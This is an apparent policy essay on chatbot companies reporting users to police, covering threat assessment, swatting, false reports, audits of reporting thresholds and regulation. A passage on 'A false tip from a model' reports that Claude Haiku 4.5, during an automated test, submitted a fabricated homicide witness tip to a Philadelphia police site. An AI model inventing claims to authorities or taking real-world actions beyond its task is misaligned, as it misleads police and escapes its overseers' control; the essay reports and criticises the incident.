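People who work in threat assessment distinguish between making a threat and posing one. The US Secret Service studied 83 people who had attacked or nearly attacked American public figures, and found that fewer than a tenth had sent a direct threat to the target or the police beforehand. A message to a company's chatbot about bombing that company is close to a direct threat. Van Rootselaar's chats were more like private planning, which is harder to recognise but probably more valuable to report.

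The July and August reports look partly defensive. A report filed after the deadline can't prevent the attack, but it protects the company from blame if the person tries again. It may also help police, who would take a second threat more seriously with the first one on file. According to Boguslaw, an investigative reporter, Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that it tracks "persons of interest" over time to notice when someone is escalating. The Journal found that Anthropic's security team was already following several of the people it reported. Either motive would lead to the same report, so the records can't show how much each one mattered.

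Anthropic also sent very little evidence in the August case. It told police that the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic", according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, but it refused to show them his messages, citing company policy. When OpenAI reported Darren Zhou, local police eventually read two months of his messages and could see that he was planning. Officers who get only a name and an alarming summary have to visit the person or trust the company. In Takáts's model, this is the situation in which a flood of reports is most harmful. Withholding the messages protects the user's privacy, but a user whose messages read like a joke might prefer that the police see them.

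A company has more to lose when a threat is against itself, and American law may also make such a threat safer to report than the same threat against strangers if the company isn't sure of the danger. Under the Stored Communications Act, a provider that doubts a threat can't easily claim a good-faith belief in an emergency. The Act has a separate exception for disclosures needed to protect the provider's own "rights or property". That exception plausibly covers a bomb threat against the provider's headquarters, but it doesn't cover a threat against somebody else's school.

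Eric Goldman, who teaches law at Santa Clara University, is somewhat sympathetic to Anthropic's position. He told the Standard that a company that stays silent faces "significant liability" if a crime follows. He expects that as AI companies become more hated, they will feel more pressure to "over-disclose" people whom the police shouldn't be targeting. The liability is less certain than he suggests, since no court has yet accepted that a chatbot company owes a duty to report, but 38 lawsuits are expensive even for a company that wins them.

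Boguslaw worries that Anthropic is combining its reports with wider monitoring. The company has advertised for an analyst to track threats including terrorism, crime and "activism", and its security managers have described using a monitoring service to steer an executive around a protest. This is a good reason to watch how Anthropic uses its reports, but none of the published police cases involves someone it reported for protesting. The three cases described here all involved a gun or a bomb, or at least a mention of one.

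### What the companies have published

OpenAI's published rule is to notify police of an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, allows it to share data when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. Anthropic's wording is much broader because it includes harm to property and doesn't mention imminence.

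OpenAI's text describes when the company *will* call the police, while Anthropic's describes when it *may*. Brinsa points out that Anthropic has published no threshold for its referrals. A user can't tell from the privacy policy whether a violent remark will lead to a police visit.

Other large companies' policies resemble Anthropic's more than OpenAI's. Google's privacy policy has long allowed it to disclose data to protect the safety of its users or the public, and Microsoft's allows disclosure to prevent death or serious injury. Meta goes a little further in its rules for Facebook and Instagram, stating that it works with police when it sees a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety. Meta wrote those rules for posts that other people can see, which are a different kind of evidence from a private conversation with a chatbot.

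OpenAI also lets users appeal against a ban. Users it reports to the police have no obvious way to appeal, and may not know they were reported. In April OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact who could be notified if the user might need support. That could give it a gentler option than the police for some users, though probably not for those planning to harm their trusted contact.

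### The cases nobody hears about

On 1 December 2026 Brinsa counted two Claude conversations that Anthropic had reported to police. A week later the San Francisco records showed five reports from chats in that city alone, which makes at least six with Heller's. The records come from the police force nearest to Anthropic's headquarters, so many of the threats in them would naturally be against Anthropic. Reports about threats to a school in Ohio or a former wife in Texas would go to other forces, and nobody has collected those. The San Francisco files therefore don't show that Anthropic reports threats against itself more readily than threats against strangers, even though it has an incentive to do so.

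OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but journalists have described only a handful of its cases. A case usually becomes public through an attack, an arrest or a request for police records. The public rarely hears about a report that led to a short doorstep conversation, or about a flag that a reviewer rightly dismissed.

This makes even the Tumbler Ridge decision hard to judge. We don't know how many users OpenAI had banned in similar circumstances without telling the police. If there were 20 and one became a killer, the chance of an attack was about 5%, and not reporting them was a serious error by the numbers used earlier. If there were 2,000, the chance was 0.05%, and reporting them all would have sent police to 1,999 people who were not about to attack anyone. O'Leary's letter doesn't give the number, and the chat logs that Corley ordered released come from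 only one user.

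## Who is harmed by false reports, and how are they abused?

Companies' false reports seldom become public, so one has to estimate F, the harm of a false report, from other reports that wrongly sent police to someone. The best documented are deliberate, such as swatting, a hoax emergency report meant to send armed police to somebody's home, school or workplace. The word comes from SWAT teams, the heavily armed American police units.

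### How common swatting is

Nobody has a reliable national count of swatting incidents. Kevin Kolbye, a former FBI agent, estimated that there were 400 in 2011 and more than 1,000 in 2019, according to Fox News. The FBI opened a national database in May 2023 and recorded 129 incidents in its first weeks, according to ABC7 News' *FBI creates a national database to track swatting*. But participation by police forces is voluntary, and the FBI doesn't publish the data.

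Counts of school hoaxes differ widely. *Villanova University was targeted by 'swatting'* (Tuquero, 2025) cites one tracker that counted 853 incidents at American schools between January 2023 and June 2024. Another group, which relies on news reports, counted 446 in the 2022–23 school year and 158 in the next. The group attributes part of the drop to prosecutions.

The Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026), a survey of emergency call centre staff, gives a better idea of the present scale. Of its 766 responses, 641 came from people whose centres had handled at least one hoax in the past year. Of these, 473 reported one to five hoaxes, 100 reported six to ten and 68 reported more than ten. If every response came from a different centre, that makes at least 1,821 hoaxes, and the United States has thousands of other centres. However, staff who had dealt with a hoax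 were probably more likely to answer, and 60 respondents couldn't give a number.

In August 2025, a group calling itself Purgatory very likely made hoax calls about at least ten American universities in five days, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Information Sharing Following College Active Shooter Reports*. Police found no gunman at any of them, but nearly all the calls caused lockdowns and panic. At the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, the all-clear took about an hour. In April 2026, federal prosecutors in Philadelphia said in *Charges Announced Against Member of Online Cybercriminal Group "Purgatory"* that they had charged a juvenile who picked the targets at random.

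The FBI reported in August 2026 that hoaxers had shifted from targeting private individuals towards targeting schools, hospitals and other public buildings. In October, four Wisconsin school districts had threats or related disruptions on the same day. The authorities classed two of the incidents as swatting, according to International Business Times UK's *Four Wisconsin School Districts Face Same-Day Threats* (2026).

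### Deaths, injuries and costs

In December 2017 two men playing the video game Call of Duty online argued over a $1.50 bet. One asked Tyler Barriss, who was in Los Angeles, to send police to his opponent's home in Wichita, Kansas. The opponent had given an address where he no longer lived. Barriss told police that he had shot his father there and was holding the rest of the family hostage. Andrew Finch, an unarmed 28-year-old who had nothing to do with the game, came to the front door, and an officer who thought he had a gun shot him dead. Barriss was sentenced to 20 years in prison, and the city later agreed to pay Finch's family $5 million. The local prosecutor didn't charge the officer.

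In 2020 a 60-year-old man in Tennessee died of a heart attack after police came to his home with guns drawn. Tuquero writes that people who wanted his Twitter username had falsely reported a murder there. In 2015 police in Maryland broke bones in a young man's face with rubber bullets after a hoax report of hostages.

Data on the financial cost of false reports are poor, and there is no reliable average. Police in Long Beach, New York, put the cost of one response in 2014 at about $100,000, but that operation was unusually large, with more than 60 officers surrounding a teenager's house.

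Deaths like Finch's seem to be rare. Suppose police answered 1,000 hoaxes a year for ten years, and only Finch and the man in Tennessee died. The risk would be one death in 5,000 responses. In the invented units used earlier, society's M was 1,000 and its F was 10. If the 1,000 stood for a single death, the risk of killing somebody would account for only 0.2 of F. Both men died at home, so the risk there is higher than at a university, but even if only a fifth of hoaxes involved homes, the risk at a home would account for only 1. Most of the harm from a false report therefore probably comes from more common harms, such as fright, arrest, lost work and wasted police time.

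### Prosecutions and bills

Courts have sent several hoaxers to prison. Tuquero lists sentences of four years for a Californian teenager who advertised swatting as a service and three years for a man in Washington State. No federal law specifically bans swatting, so prosecutors use laws against threats and certain hoaxes, mainly those about crimes such as bombings and terrorism.

A Senate bill would extend the hoax law to any intentionally false report that could be expected to cause an emergency response. The maximum sentence would be five years in prison, 20 if somebody is seriously hurt and life if somebody dies, according to Policy Soup's *Preserving Safe Communities by Ending Swatting Act of 2025*. Congress Docket's *Preserving Safe Communities by Ending Swatting Act of 2025* lists no action on the bill since senators introduced it in January 2025. Another bill, the U.S. House of Representatives'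 *Swatting Registry Best Practices Act of 2025* (2026), would require the Attorney General to issue guidance on swatting registries. Seattle has had one since 2018, which lets people who fear a hoax tell police in advance.

The Senate bill wouldn't affect a provider that reports a user by mistake, since the offence requires an intention to mislead. That is fair, because the provider hasn't done anything malicious. But it means the law punishes deliberate false reports heavily and hardly punishes careless ones, even when the police visit is the same for the person reported.

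### What carries over to a company's report

A hoax caller usually describes a crime that is already happening. Daniel Flannery, who directs a violence-prevention centre at Case Western Reserve University, told Tuquero that most of the deaths and injuries in such attacks come in the first three to eight minutes, so police can't check every call before they send a large force. A chatbot company is usually reporting something a user may do later, which gives police time to make enquiries. For example, deputies spoke to Darren Zhou's former girlfriend before they arrested him. So swatting is closer to the worst result of a company's false report than to the typical one. Hoax calls and company reports are more alike when the user gives a time, as in the threat to bomb Anthropic's office "that afternoon".

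The hoaxer also hides their identity and invents the story most likely to bring armed police to the door, whereas a company doesn't want to provoke an armed raid. The company's report names an account holder, can include the actual messages and comes from an organisation that police can phone back. If the user was writing a novel, an officer who reads the messages may see that at once.

These advantages disappear if the company withholds the text, as Anthropic did when it reported a threat against its chief executive in August. A good reputation can also make a mistake more dangerous, because officers who have found a company's earlier reports accurate would have less reason to doubt a false one. According to the FBI, one sign of a hoax is that only one caller has reported the emergency. That sign is useless for a chat that nobody outside the company has seen, because even a true report would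 come from a single source.

### Framed users and fake police officers

A malicious person could also get a company to make the false report. Lexipol's *Swatting and False Emergency Calls* describes "swatting by proxy", in which a hoaxer tricks a crisis hotline into calling the police. Somebody could do the same to a chatbot company by typing threats into another person's account. This could be a former partner who still knew the password, or anyone who shared the computer.

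No case of someone using a chatbot to frame another person seems to have become public, but people have framed others in similar ways. Juan Thompson, a former journalist, harassed an ex-girlfriend for months and in 2017 made bomb threats against Jewish community centres, some in her name. He was sentenced to five years in prison. An anonymous tip to the CyberTipline had also accused her of having child abuse images, and the FBI's complaint treated the tip as part of his harassment.

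In Thompson's case the threats came from outside her accounts, which helped investigators clear her. A user whose own account contained the threats, perhaps next to real conversations about a bad week, would be much harder to clear. Reviewers could check whether the messages came from an unfamiliar device or place, although that wouldn't expose someone in the same house. Officers could ask who else uses the account before treating the account holder as the author.

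Criminals have also posed as police to get users' data through emergency requests, which leave companies little time to check. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' home addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses to hackers who forged such requests. In November 2024 the FBI warned companies that criminals were increasingly sending fake requests from hacked government email accounts. Swatters could use home addresses obtained this way.

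The same trick could work on companies that report users on their own initiative. A company that sends chats to hundreds of police forces must make sure each recipient is a police officer, including anyone who writes back and asks for more information. The direct contact that OpenAI promised Canadian police is easier to verify than a separate inbox for each town's police.

### A false tip from a model

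The Philadelphia police run a website, PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send information about old killings. On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip there that appeared to come from a person. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields empty. Its instructions barred it from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but not from sending forms.

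The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the centre where police vet tips. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The department called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the department had not known about the tip until then.

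Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar incidents as having had "minimal real-world impact". That is true of the tip, which accused nobody and led to no police work. The tip also told Bot Mutiny's readers little about the model's motive, since Anthropic says the model was only producing example content. The slow discovery is more worrying, because if the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent weeks looking for a witness who didn't exist, and nobody at Anthropic would have known to stop them.

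Police can check almost nothing about a tip sent through an anonymous web form, so a false one is easy to send and easy to discard. If models or their users send many more false tips this way, police will probably filter vague anonymous tips more strictly. Some of the tips they filter out will be from real witnesses who were afraid to give their names.

### Police visits to people in a crisis

Some users who threaten others also write about suicide, as Zhou did, so a provider that reports threats will send police to some people in a mental-health crisis.

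Such visits can be deadly in the United States. About a fifth of the people American police have shot dead since 2015 showed signs of mental illness, according to the Washington Post's database. The newspaper also counted 178 cases from 2019 to 2021 in which police killed the person they had come to help. Neither figure shows how risky a visit is, because nobody knows how many ended peacefully. Emergency calls also tend to come when somebody is already holding a knife or threatening to jump, whereas a chat report may come days earlier.

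There is little evidence on emergency visits that companies set off. Facebook said in 2018 that its suicide-detection system had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people in a year. It didn't publish how many of them had been in danger, or how many visits ended in an arrest, an injury or a forced stay in hospital. These cases would be the obvious place to look for the harm that false reports do to people in a crisis, since the company chose them.

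### Jokes and fiction

In 2013 Justin Carter, a Texas teenager, wrote during a Facebook argument about a video game that he would shoot up a kindergarten, and added that he was joking. A stranger in Canada reported him. He spent about five months in jail, where other inmates beat him, before an anonymous donor paid his $500,000 bail.

In 2013 a jury convicted Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, of conspiring to kidnap women after his wife found chats in which he described cooking and eating them. A judge overturned the verdict in 2014 because the chats were fantasy, and an appeals court later agreed. Valle had spent about 20 months in custody by the time the judge ruled. He had also looked up one of the women in a police database, so it would have been reasonable for a reviewer at a chatbot company to escalate his chats.

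These cases show that people are arrested over jokes and fantasies, but not how often, and in both a person rather than a company raised the alarm. Monitoring software in American schools is a closer comparison. Companies such as Gaggle scan what pupils write on school accounts and alert school staff, who may call the police. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee had made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans after friends teased her about her tan. The software flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. She was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell.

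The same investigation obtained records from two school districts. In Lawrence, Kansas, the software raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials dismissed almost two thirds of them. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. In Polk County, Florida, about 500 alerts over four years led to 72 cases in which the authorities had a child involuntarily held for psychiatric examination. The records don't show how many of the 72 were necessary. School staff know their pupils, but a chatbot company's reviewers don't know its users, so a company would probably need to dismiss a larger share of its flags to do as little harm.

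### People who stop asking for help

A false report can also harm people who are never reported, if they hear about it and decide to keep quiet. The surveys that Edwards cites asked therapists about this, but the people who kept quiet can give better evidence.

Blanchard and Farber (2020) studied 66 therapy patients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy per cent said they did so because they feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all being forced into hospital. Many thought that even mild suicidal thoughts would lead to this, which is usually wrong. Nearly half said they would be more honest if they understood what would put them in hospital.

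Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues (2020) surveyed more than 2,000 people who had contacted the American domestic violence hotline, many of whom lived under laws that require some professionals to report abuse. Over a third had at some time not asked for help because they feared a report. Most of those whose abuse was reported said that the report had made things worse. The abuse was real in these cases, so a high share of accurate reports doesn't show that reporting helps the person concerned. However, the survey only covered people who had contacted a hotline, and people whom a report had rescued may have had no reason to do so.

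Nobody has published a comparable study of chatbot users, but many people could be affected. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be 1.8 million people. If fear of the police made one in 100 of them stop writing, 18,000 people would stop, or 150 for each of the 120 attackers in the invented example. Whether they would be worse off depends on how good the chatbot is at getting them to see a doctor or talk to a friend, and on whether they would tell anybody else.

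## How can anyone tell whether a company reports too much or too little?

The number of reports a company sends doesn't show whether its reporting threshold is too high or too low, and neither does the number that turn out to be real. Outsiders tend to judge companies by the first number and, less often, by the second.

OpenAI made about 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or one for every six million of its 1.2 billion weekly users. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime put the world's homicide rate in 2021 at 5.8 per 100,000. If ChatGPT's users killed at that rate, they would kill about 17,000 people a quarter. The gap between 200 and 17,000 doesn't show that OpenAI reports too little, because nobody knows how many of those killings it could have seen coming. Many killings are unplanned, and few killers will have described their plans to a chatbot.

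Trends in the number of reports are no easier to interpret, because the count also rises when a company gains users, its software improves or a famous attack leads people to write about violence. Changes to the product can also affect the count. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will soon be able to end a chat when someone fixates on violence. A user whose chat ends early writes less, so reviewers may refer fewer people even if their criteria stay the same.

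### Three reports, three hit rates

A company's hit rate, the share of its reports that were right, depends on what counts as right. Focal News describes three threats from the San Francisco police records in detail: the Oklahoma man with a pistol, the user with 20 pounds of explosive and the user with a rifle. If a report is right whenever the user really wrote a threat, Anthropic's hit rate for these three is three out of three. If the employee who spoke to police also had to find the threat credible, it is one out of three. If police had to arrest somebody, it is zero as far as anyone knows.

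None of these tests shows whether the person would have hurt someone, because an attack that police prevented looks the same afterwards as an empty boast. A workable substitute is to count the cases in which investigators found evidence at the time, such as a weapon, a step towards the attack, or a victim who confirms earlier harassment. Darren Zhou's case meets that test because his former girlfriend had the screenshots, even though his lawyer said he owned no guns. The test would miss some people who hadn't started preparing and include some who would never have acted, but two people applying it to the same file would usually agree.

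### An audit of the cases nobody reported

A hit rate covers only the cases that the company reported, however carefully it is defined. To learn about the cases the company didn't report, somebody has to read some of them.

A company's software flags 100,000 cases in a year. Its reviewers report 1,000 of them to police, and 200 of those (20%) prove serious. Auditors then draw 2,000 cases at random from the 99,000 unreported ones and judge four (0.2%) serious. At that rate, about 198 of the unreported cases were serious, so the company reported about half of the roughly 398 serious cases its software flagged.

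The estimate is rough because it rests on only four cases, and another random sample might easily have contained two or eight. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 50 missed cases to about 500, so the company may have caught anywhere from 28% to 79% of the serious cases. To bring the estimate within about 20% either way, the auditors would need to find roughly 100 serious cases, which means reading 50,000 files. At ten minutes each, that would take more than 8,000 hours.

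Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly call one harmless case in 1,000 serious, they will find two such cases in a sample of 2,000, which would be half of the four they marked as serious. A second reader should therefore check every case the first marks as serious. The auditors should also read some cases that the company did report, without knowing which ones those are. Otherwise the comparison is between 200 people whom police judged after visiting them and four whom auditors judged from a chat.

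Doctors once had a similar problem with prostate cancer. They usually took a biopsy only if a blood test gave a reading above 4.0, so they didn't know how many cancers they were missing below that threshold. One large trial offered every man a biopsy at the end, whatever his reading. *Prevalence of Prostate Cancer among Men with a Prostate-Specific Antigen Level ≤4.0 ng per Milliliter* (Thompson, Pauler and colleagues, 2004) reported that 449 of 2,950 men whose readings had never exceeded 4.0 had cancer. That didn't prove the threshold was too high, since many prostate cancers never do any harm, and only 67 of the 449 were high-grade.

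Without an audit, a company can improve its hit rate by reporting less. Suppose another company had the same 398 serious cases, filed only the 50 reports it was surest of and was right about 40 of them. In the invented units used earlier, a missed threat does 1,000 units of harm and a false report does 10. This company's hit rate would be 80%, but its errors would do about 358,000 units of harm, compared with 206,000 for the company whose hit rate was 20%.

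### The cases closest to the line

A company that catches half of the serious cases may have failed or may have done as well as anyone could, depending on where the other half are among the unreported cases. Suppose two companies both get the audit result above, and auditors then look at the 2,000 unreported cases that came closest to being reported.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious cases among the 2,000 | 60 (3%) | 4 (0.2%) |
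| Harm avoided by reporting all 2,000 | 60,000 | 4,000 |
| Harm done by the extra false reports | 19,400 | 19,960 |

Company A is under-reporting. Company B misses just as many serious cases but isn't under-reporting, because its missed cases are scattered among tens of thousands of harmless ones that look the same. Company B needs better software or better reviewers, and a lower reporting threshold would only send police to more harmless people.

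Answering this question takes much less work than estimating the number of missed threats. If auditors read 1,000 of the 2,000 close calls, about a month's work for one person, they would expect to find about 30 serious cases at Company A and two at Company B. The 95% intervals for the share of serious cases would be about 2% to 4.3% at Company A and about 0.02% to 0.7% at Company B. Society's threshold in the example is 1%, so Company A's interval would be entirely above it and Company B's entirely below it.

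Someone who rejects the invented values for how bad each error is could still use the audit. Company A declined to report cases with a 3% chance of being serious, so it behaved as if a missed threat were at most about 32 times as bad as a false report. Debating whether 32 is too low is more useful than debating whether 1,000 reports is a lot.

OpenAI already has a set of close calls, the cases it escalates for deeper investigation but doesn't refer to police. An auditor reviewing them would find cases like the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account.

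The same test can show over-reporting. If police found only two serious cases among the weakest 500 of the company's 1,000 reports, those 500 would have prevented 2,000 units of harm and caused 4,980. The company would be reporting too much even if 20% of all its reports identified serious cases.

Researchers on policing use the term "infra-marginality" for the mistake of judging a threshold by an average. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017) analysed 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that comparing the hit rates of police searches could be misleading about whether officers searched some groups of drivers on weaker evidence.

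An audit of flagged cases can't find people whom the software never flagged, and a random sample of users probably won't either. The imaginary chatbot in the first section had 12 unflagged attackers among 1.2 billion users, so an auditor who read the chats of a million users would have about a one in 100 chance of finding one. It is more practical to start from attacks that happened and check whether each attacker had an account and whether anything had flagged it. Companies can also plant realistic test conversations to see whether the software flags them, although this tests only for the kinds of threat that the testers thought of.

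### Who could read the sample

Reading the 2,000 conversations in the random sample would intrude on the privacy of people who are nearly all harmless. The company's own staff could do it with little extra intrusion, since employees already read flagged chats under confidentiality rules, but they would be judging their colleagues' work.

Police would be the worst choice, because giving them the sample would amount to reporting 2,000 people. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it would probably also be illegal in the United States, since there would be no emergency to justify the disclosure.

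The best compromise seems to be for outside threat assessors or clinicians to audit cases on the company's secure systems, with names removed, and take away only a verdict and a reason for each case. The chats could still identify people, because users write about their street, their employer and their ex-wife, so the auditors would need the same confidentiality duties as the staff.

Auditors would also find people who might still be dangerous, and would need a rule for sending those cases straight back to the company for a fresh decision. Auditing cases that are a year old would make this rarer and let the auditors check what each person did next, but it would delay the discovery of a bad reporting threshold by a year.

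### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

Most of the law-enforcement figures that the two companies publish concern requests that governments *send*, not reports that the company volunteers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Government requests for user data | January–June 2026: 620 for account details, 146 for content, 28 emergencies | Separate half-yearly reports |
| Child-safety reports | Yes | Yes, by method of detection |
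| Account bans and appeals | Not on its transparency page | 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals, 42,000 reversals (January–June 2026) |
| Reports to police about violence | "Over 200" for July–September 2026, in a blog post | None |

In its report for the second half of 2025, OpenAI listed ten emergency requests and said it had disclosed data in response to one. Such figures cover only requests, so they leave out cases like Zhou's, which OpenAI reported to the FBI without being asked. If agents had come back with a warrant for the rest of his chats, the warrant would have counted as a content request. Emergency requests are therefore a poor measure of how often OpenAI talks to police about danger. It volunteered more than 200 reports in three months, but received 28 emergency requests in the six months before.

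Anthropic's ban figures are the closest thing to an error rate on either company's transparency page. Anthropic reversed about 11% of the bans that users appealed, but only 0.4% of all bans. The true share of mistaken bans could be between those figures or outside that range, because only 3.5% of banned users appealed. Spammers have little reason to appeal, and a wrongly banned customer may move to another chatbot. There is no similar check, even a rough one, on reports to police.

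Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies don't describe who decides whether to report a conversation, how fast they decide, or what happens to the conversations that reviewers decide not to report. An audit would have to sample those unreported conversations.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI says the reports will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that it hasn't listed the measures and will decide for itself which findings are meaningful. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the October announcement also didn't say how many accounts OpenAI had banned or paused, or how many chats ChatGPT had ended.

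The law requires companies to publish little of the information needed to tell whether they report too much or too little. The EU's Digital Services Act requires many online services to publish error rates for their automated moderation, but not figures on their reports to police about threats to life. Canada's Bill C-34 would require companies to disclose how many notifications they sent, but nothing about the cases they didn't report.

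### The figures an outsider would need

| Figure | Who has it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Users, and accounts flagged for violence | Company | Separating growth in traffic from a change in caution |
| Flagged accounts that a person read, and how long that took | Company | Finding cases that went unreported only because nobody got to them |
| Escalated cases, and whether each ended in a report, a ban or neither | Company | Identifying the close calls |
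| People reported, by country and type of target | Company | Counting people rather than documents, and separating threats against the company itself |
| Number of serious cases in a sample of unreported ones, with the definition of "serious" | Outside auditors | Estimating missed threats |
| Attackers who had an account, and whether the software had flagged it | Police and company | Finding misses that no audit can reach |
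| What police found after each report | Police | Calculating the hit rate, especially for the weakest reports |

The row on reading times matters because the Pulitzer Center describes OpenAI's review team as unable to keep up. A company with a sensible threshold but a three-week backlog would still miss attacks, and lowering the threshold would lengthen the backlog.

Police would have to send back a short form for each report. It would need to cover:

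- whether an officer read the report in time to act on it
- whether police already knew the person, and what the report added
- whether they found a weapon, signs of preparation or a frightened victim
- any innocent explanation, such as a story, a joke or somebody else using the account
- whether anyone was hurt or held in custody because of the visit.

Police rarely give companies feedback on their reports now, but they could, since Italy's financial intelligence unit already scores the risk of every bank report it receives. At OpenAI's reporting rate for the third quarter of 2026, police forces around the world would fill in only about 800 feedback forms a year. Getting forms back for false alarms would be harder. An officer who made an arrest has a reason to return the form, but one who found that the user was only writing a novel may not bother, so the company would also have to publish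 how many forms were not returned.

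## Which rules would bring reporting closer to the right level?

Better figures could show that a company's reporting threshold was wrong, but the company would still need a reason to change it. Lawmakers can change three costs in the threshold formula, p* = (F + K) / (F + M): the provider's cost for a missed threat (M), for a false report (F) and for sending any report (K). A rule can also change how much the provider finds out about its users, which the formula treats as fixed. A company that reports too little needs a higher M or a lower F, and one that reports too much needs a lower M or a higher F, so a rule that improves one company's reporting can make another's worse.

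### Smaller fines for a miss, larger ones for having no process

Cutting the fine for a single missed threat lowers M, so a provider that fears the fine stops sending reports it doesn't believe in. Takáts recommended this for banks, and American bank regulators moved towards it in 2026 when they proposed concentrating on systemic failures. The Italian inspections suggest that mild discipline can lead to more good reports, and Dutch banks sent few but fairly good reports while their fines were small.

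Reducing fines helps only where fines already exist, and American and Canadian chatbot companies face no statutory penalty for missing a threat of violence. They would respond mainly to a large penalty for failing to run a sound process, such as having no reviewers, keeping no records or leaving a backlog unread. A regulator could impose that penalty before any attack and without showing that the company knew about a particular user, so a company could not avoid it by switching its detector off.

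Canada's Bill C-34 sets higher maximum penalties for offences such as disobeying the regulator's order. According to *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osler, the maximum for breaking the Act is the greater of C$10 million and 3% of global revenue, rising to C$20 million or 5% for these offences. A company that corrects a fault would therefore risk less than one that refuses to. But the bill doesn't require companies to have a process for reporting threats to police, so they couldn't be fined for lacking one.

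Penalising bad process can also improve a company's paperwork without improving its reporting. A company could train its reviewers, record every decision and still report only the users it thinks more likely than not to kill somebody. Regulators would struggle to treat a missed threat as "isolated" after a school shooting. Supporters of a duty to warn, whose argument Fortune (2026) calls appealing, will want a company held responsible for a threat it failed to report, however good its procedures were.

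### Charging for reports

Takáts's fee for each report raises K. In the invented example, a fee of 4.9 units brings the pressured provider to the right threshold but makes the unregulated one stop reporting, so the fee suits only companies that already have a lot to lose from a miss. No country seems to charge such a fee, and the case for it is entirely theoretical.

Another problem with the fee is that a company pays the same to report a probable killer as to report a joke. A charge of about 5 units for each *false* report would give the pressured provider the same threshold. On a report with a 90% chance of being right, the company would then expect to lose about 0.5 units instead of 4.9. A government could do this by refunding the fee whenever police found a real danger. Police would have to decide which reports were false, though, and a force that wants more tips has little reason to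 rule against the companies that send them.

A cheaper way to discourage weak reports is to require the reviewer to write a paragraph for the police, covering what the user wrote, why it looks real and what might explain it innocently. This might take ten minutes and would give the police useful information. The rule would no longer discourage weak reports once software wrote the paragraph.

Liability for reckless false reports raises F, but only for careless companies. American law already denies immunity to providers that are reckless in reporting child abuse images, and this didn't stop Amazon from sending more than a million false reports. The pictures came from the public web, so there was no user to sue. Users who are reported seldom learn who reported them, so a regulator would probably have to enforce the rule. The definition of recklessness should be clear enough for a reviewer on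 a night shift to apply. It could cover, for example, sending a conversation that no person has read or leaving out a passage that shows it is fiction. If the definition were vaguer, company lawyers would advise against reporting doubtful cases, some of which are real threats.

### Protection with conditions

A safe harbour can lower F without encouraging companies to forward threats in bulk if it covers only reports that a trained person has read in good faith and under a written policy. The defence in the American Stored Communications Act is close to this, if the Act covers chatbots. Congress could settle that question by naming chatbot companies in the statute.

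Lawmakers must also decide whether to protect a decision *not* to report. California's rule for therapists favours warning, because only a warning guarantees immunity. Protecting both decisions would remove that bias, but it would lower M along with F, and companies would then be guided mostly by concern for their reputations. Suppose that bad headlines cost the unregulated provider 3 units per report, which puts its threshold at 87%. If a safe harbour cut its M and F to a tenth, the threshold would be 4/1.5, which is more than 100%, so the provider would report nobody. Protecting decisions not to report is therefore safe only if something else, such as an audit, deters companies from making those decisions unreasonably.

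Human review can become a formality. Lior warns that human oversight has proved fragile in other technologies, and a county official in New York admitted approving therapists' reports without reading the details. A reviewer who agrees with the software 300 times a day would still technically meet a requirement for human review. Regulators could test for this by planting harmless conversations among the flags and checking whether reviewers dismiss them.

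### The New York University framework

*Between 988 and 911* (2026), a report from New York University's Center on Tech Policy named after the American crisis line and emergency number, includes a similar set of conditions. It covers private signs of violent planning that a chatbot company sees before anyone has made a public threat or clearly broken the law. According to the Social Science Research Council, its main idea is to separate what a company does about a user from what it tells the government.

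| What the provider finds | Response under the framework |
|---|---|
| A credible, specific and imminent threat of serious violence | A person reviews the case, and the provider refers it to the authorities |
| Concerning content that isn't clearly illegal | The provider decides what to do |
| A case linked to a personal crisis | The 988 line is a possible source of support |

Chatbot companies covered by the framework would have to write, publish and follow a "violence escalation policy" that came with privacy protections. They would have no general duty to monitor their users. They would be held accountable for carrying out the policy in good faith, so an honest misjudgement would presumably bring little penalty. This raises M in the formula for the clearest threats and for companies that ignore their own rules, and leaves it low elsewhere.

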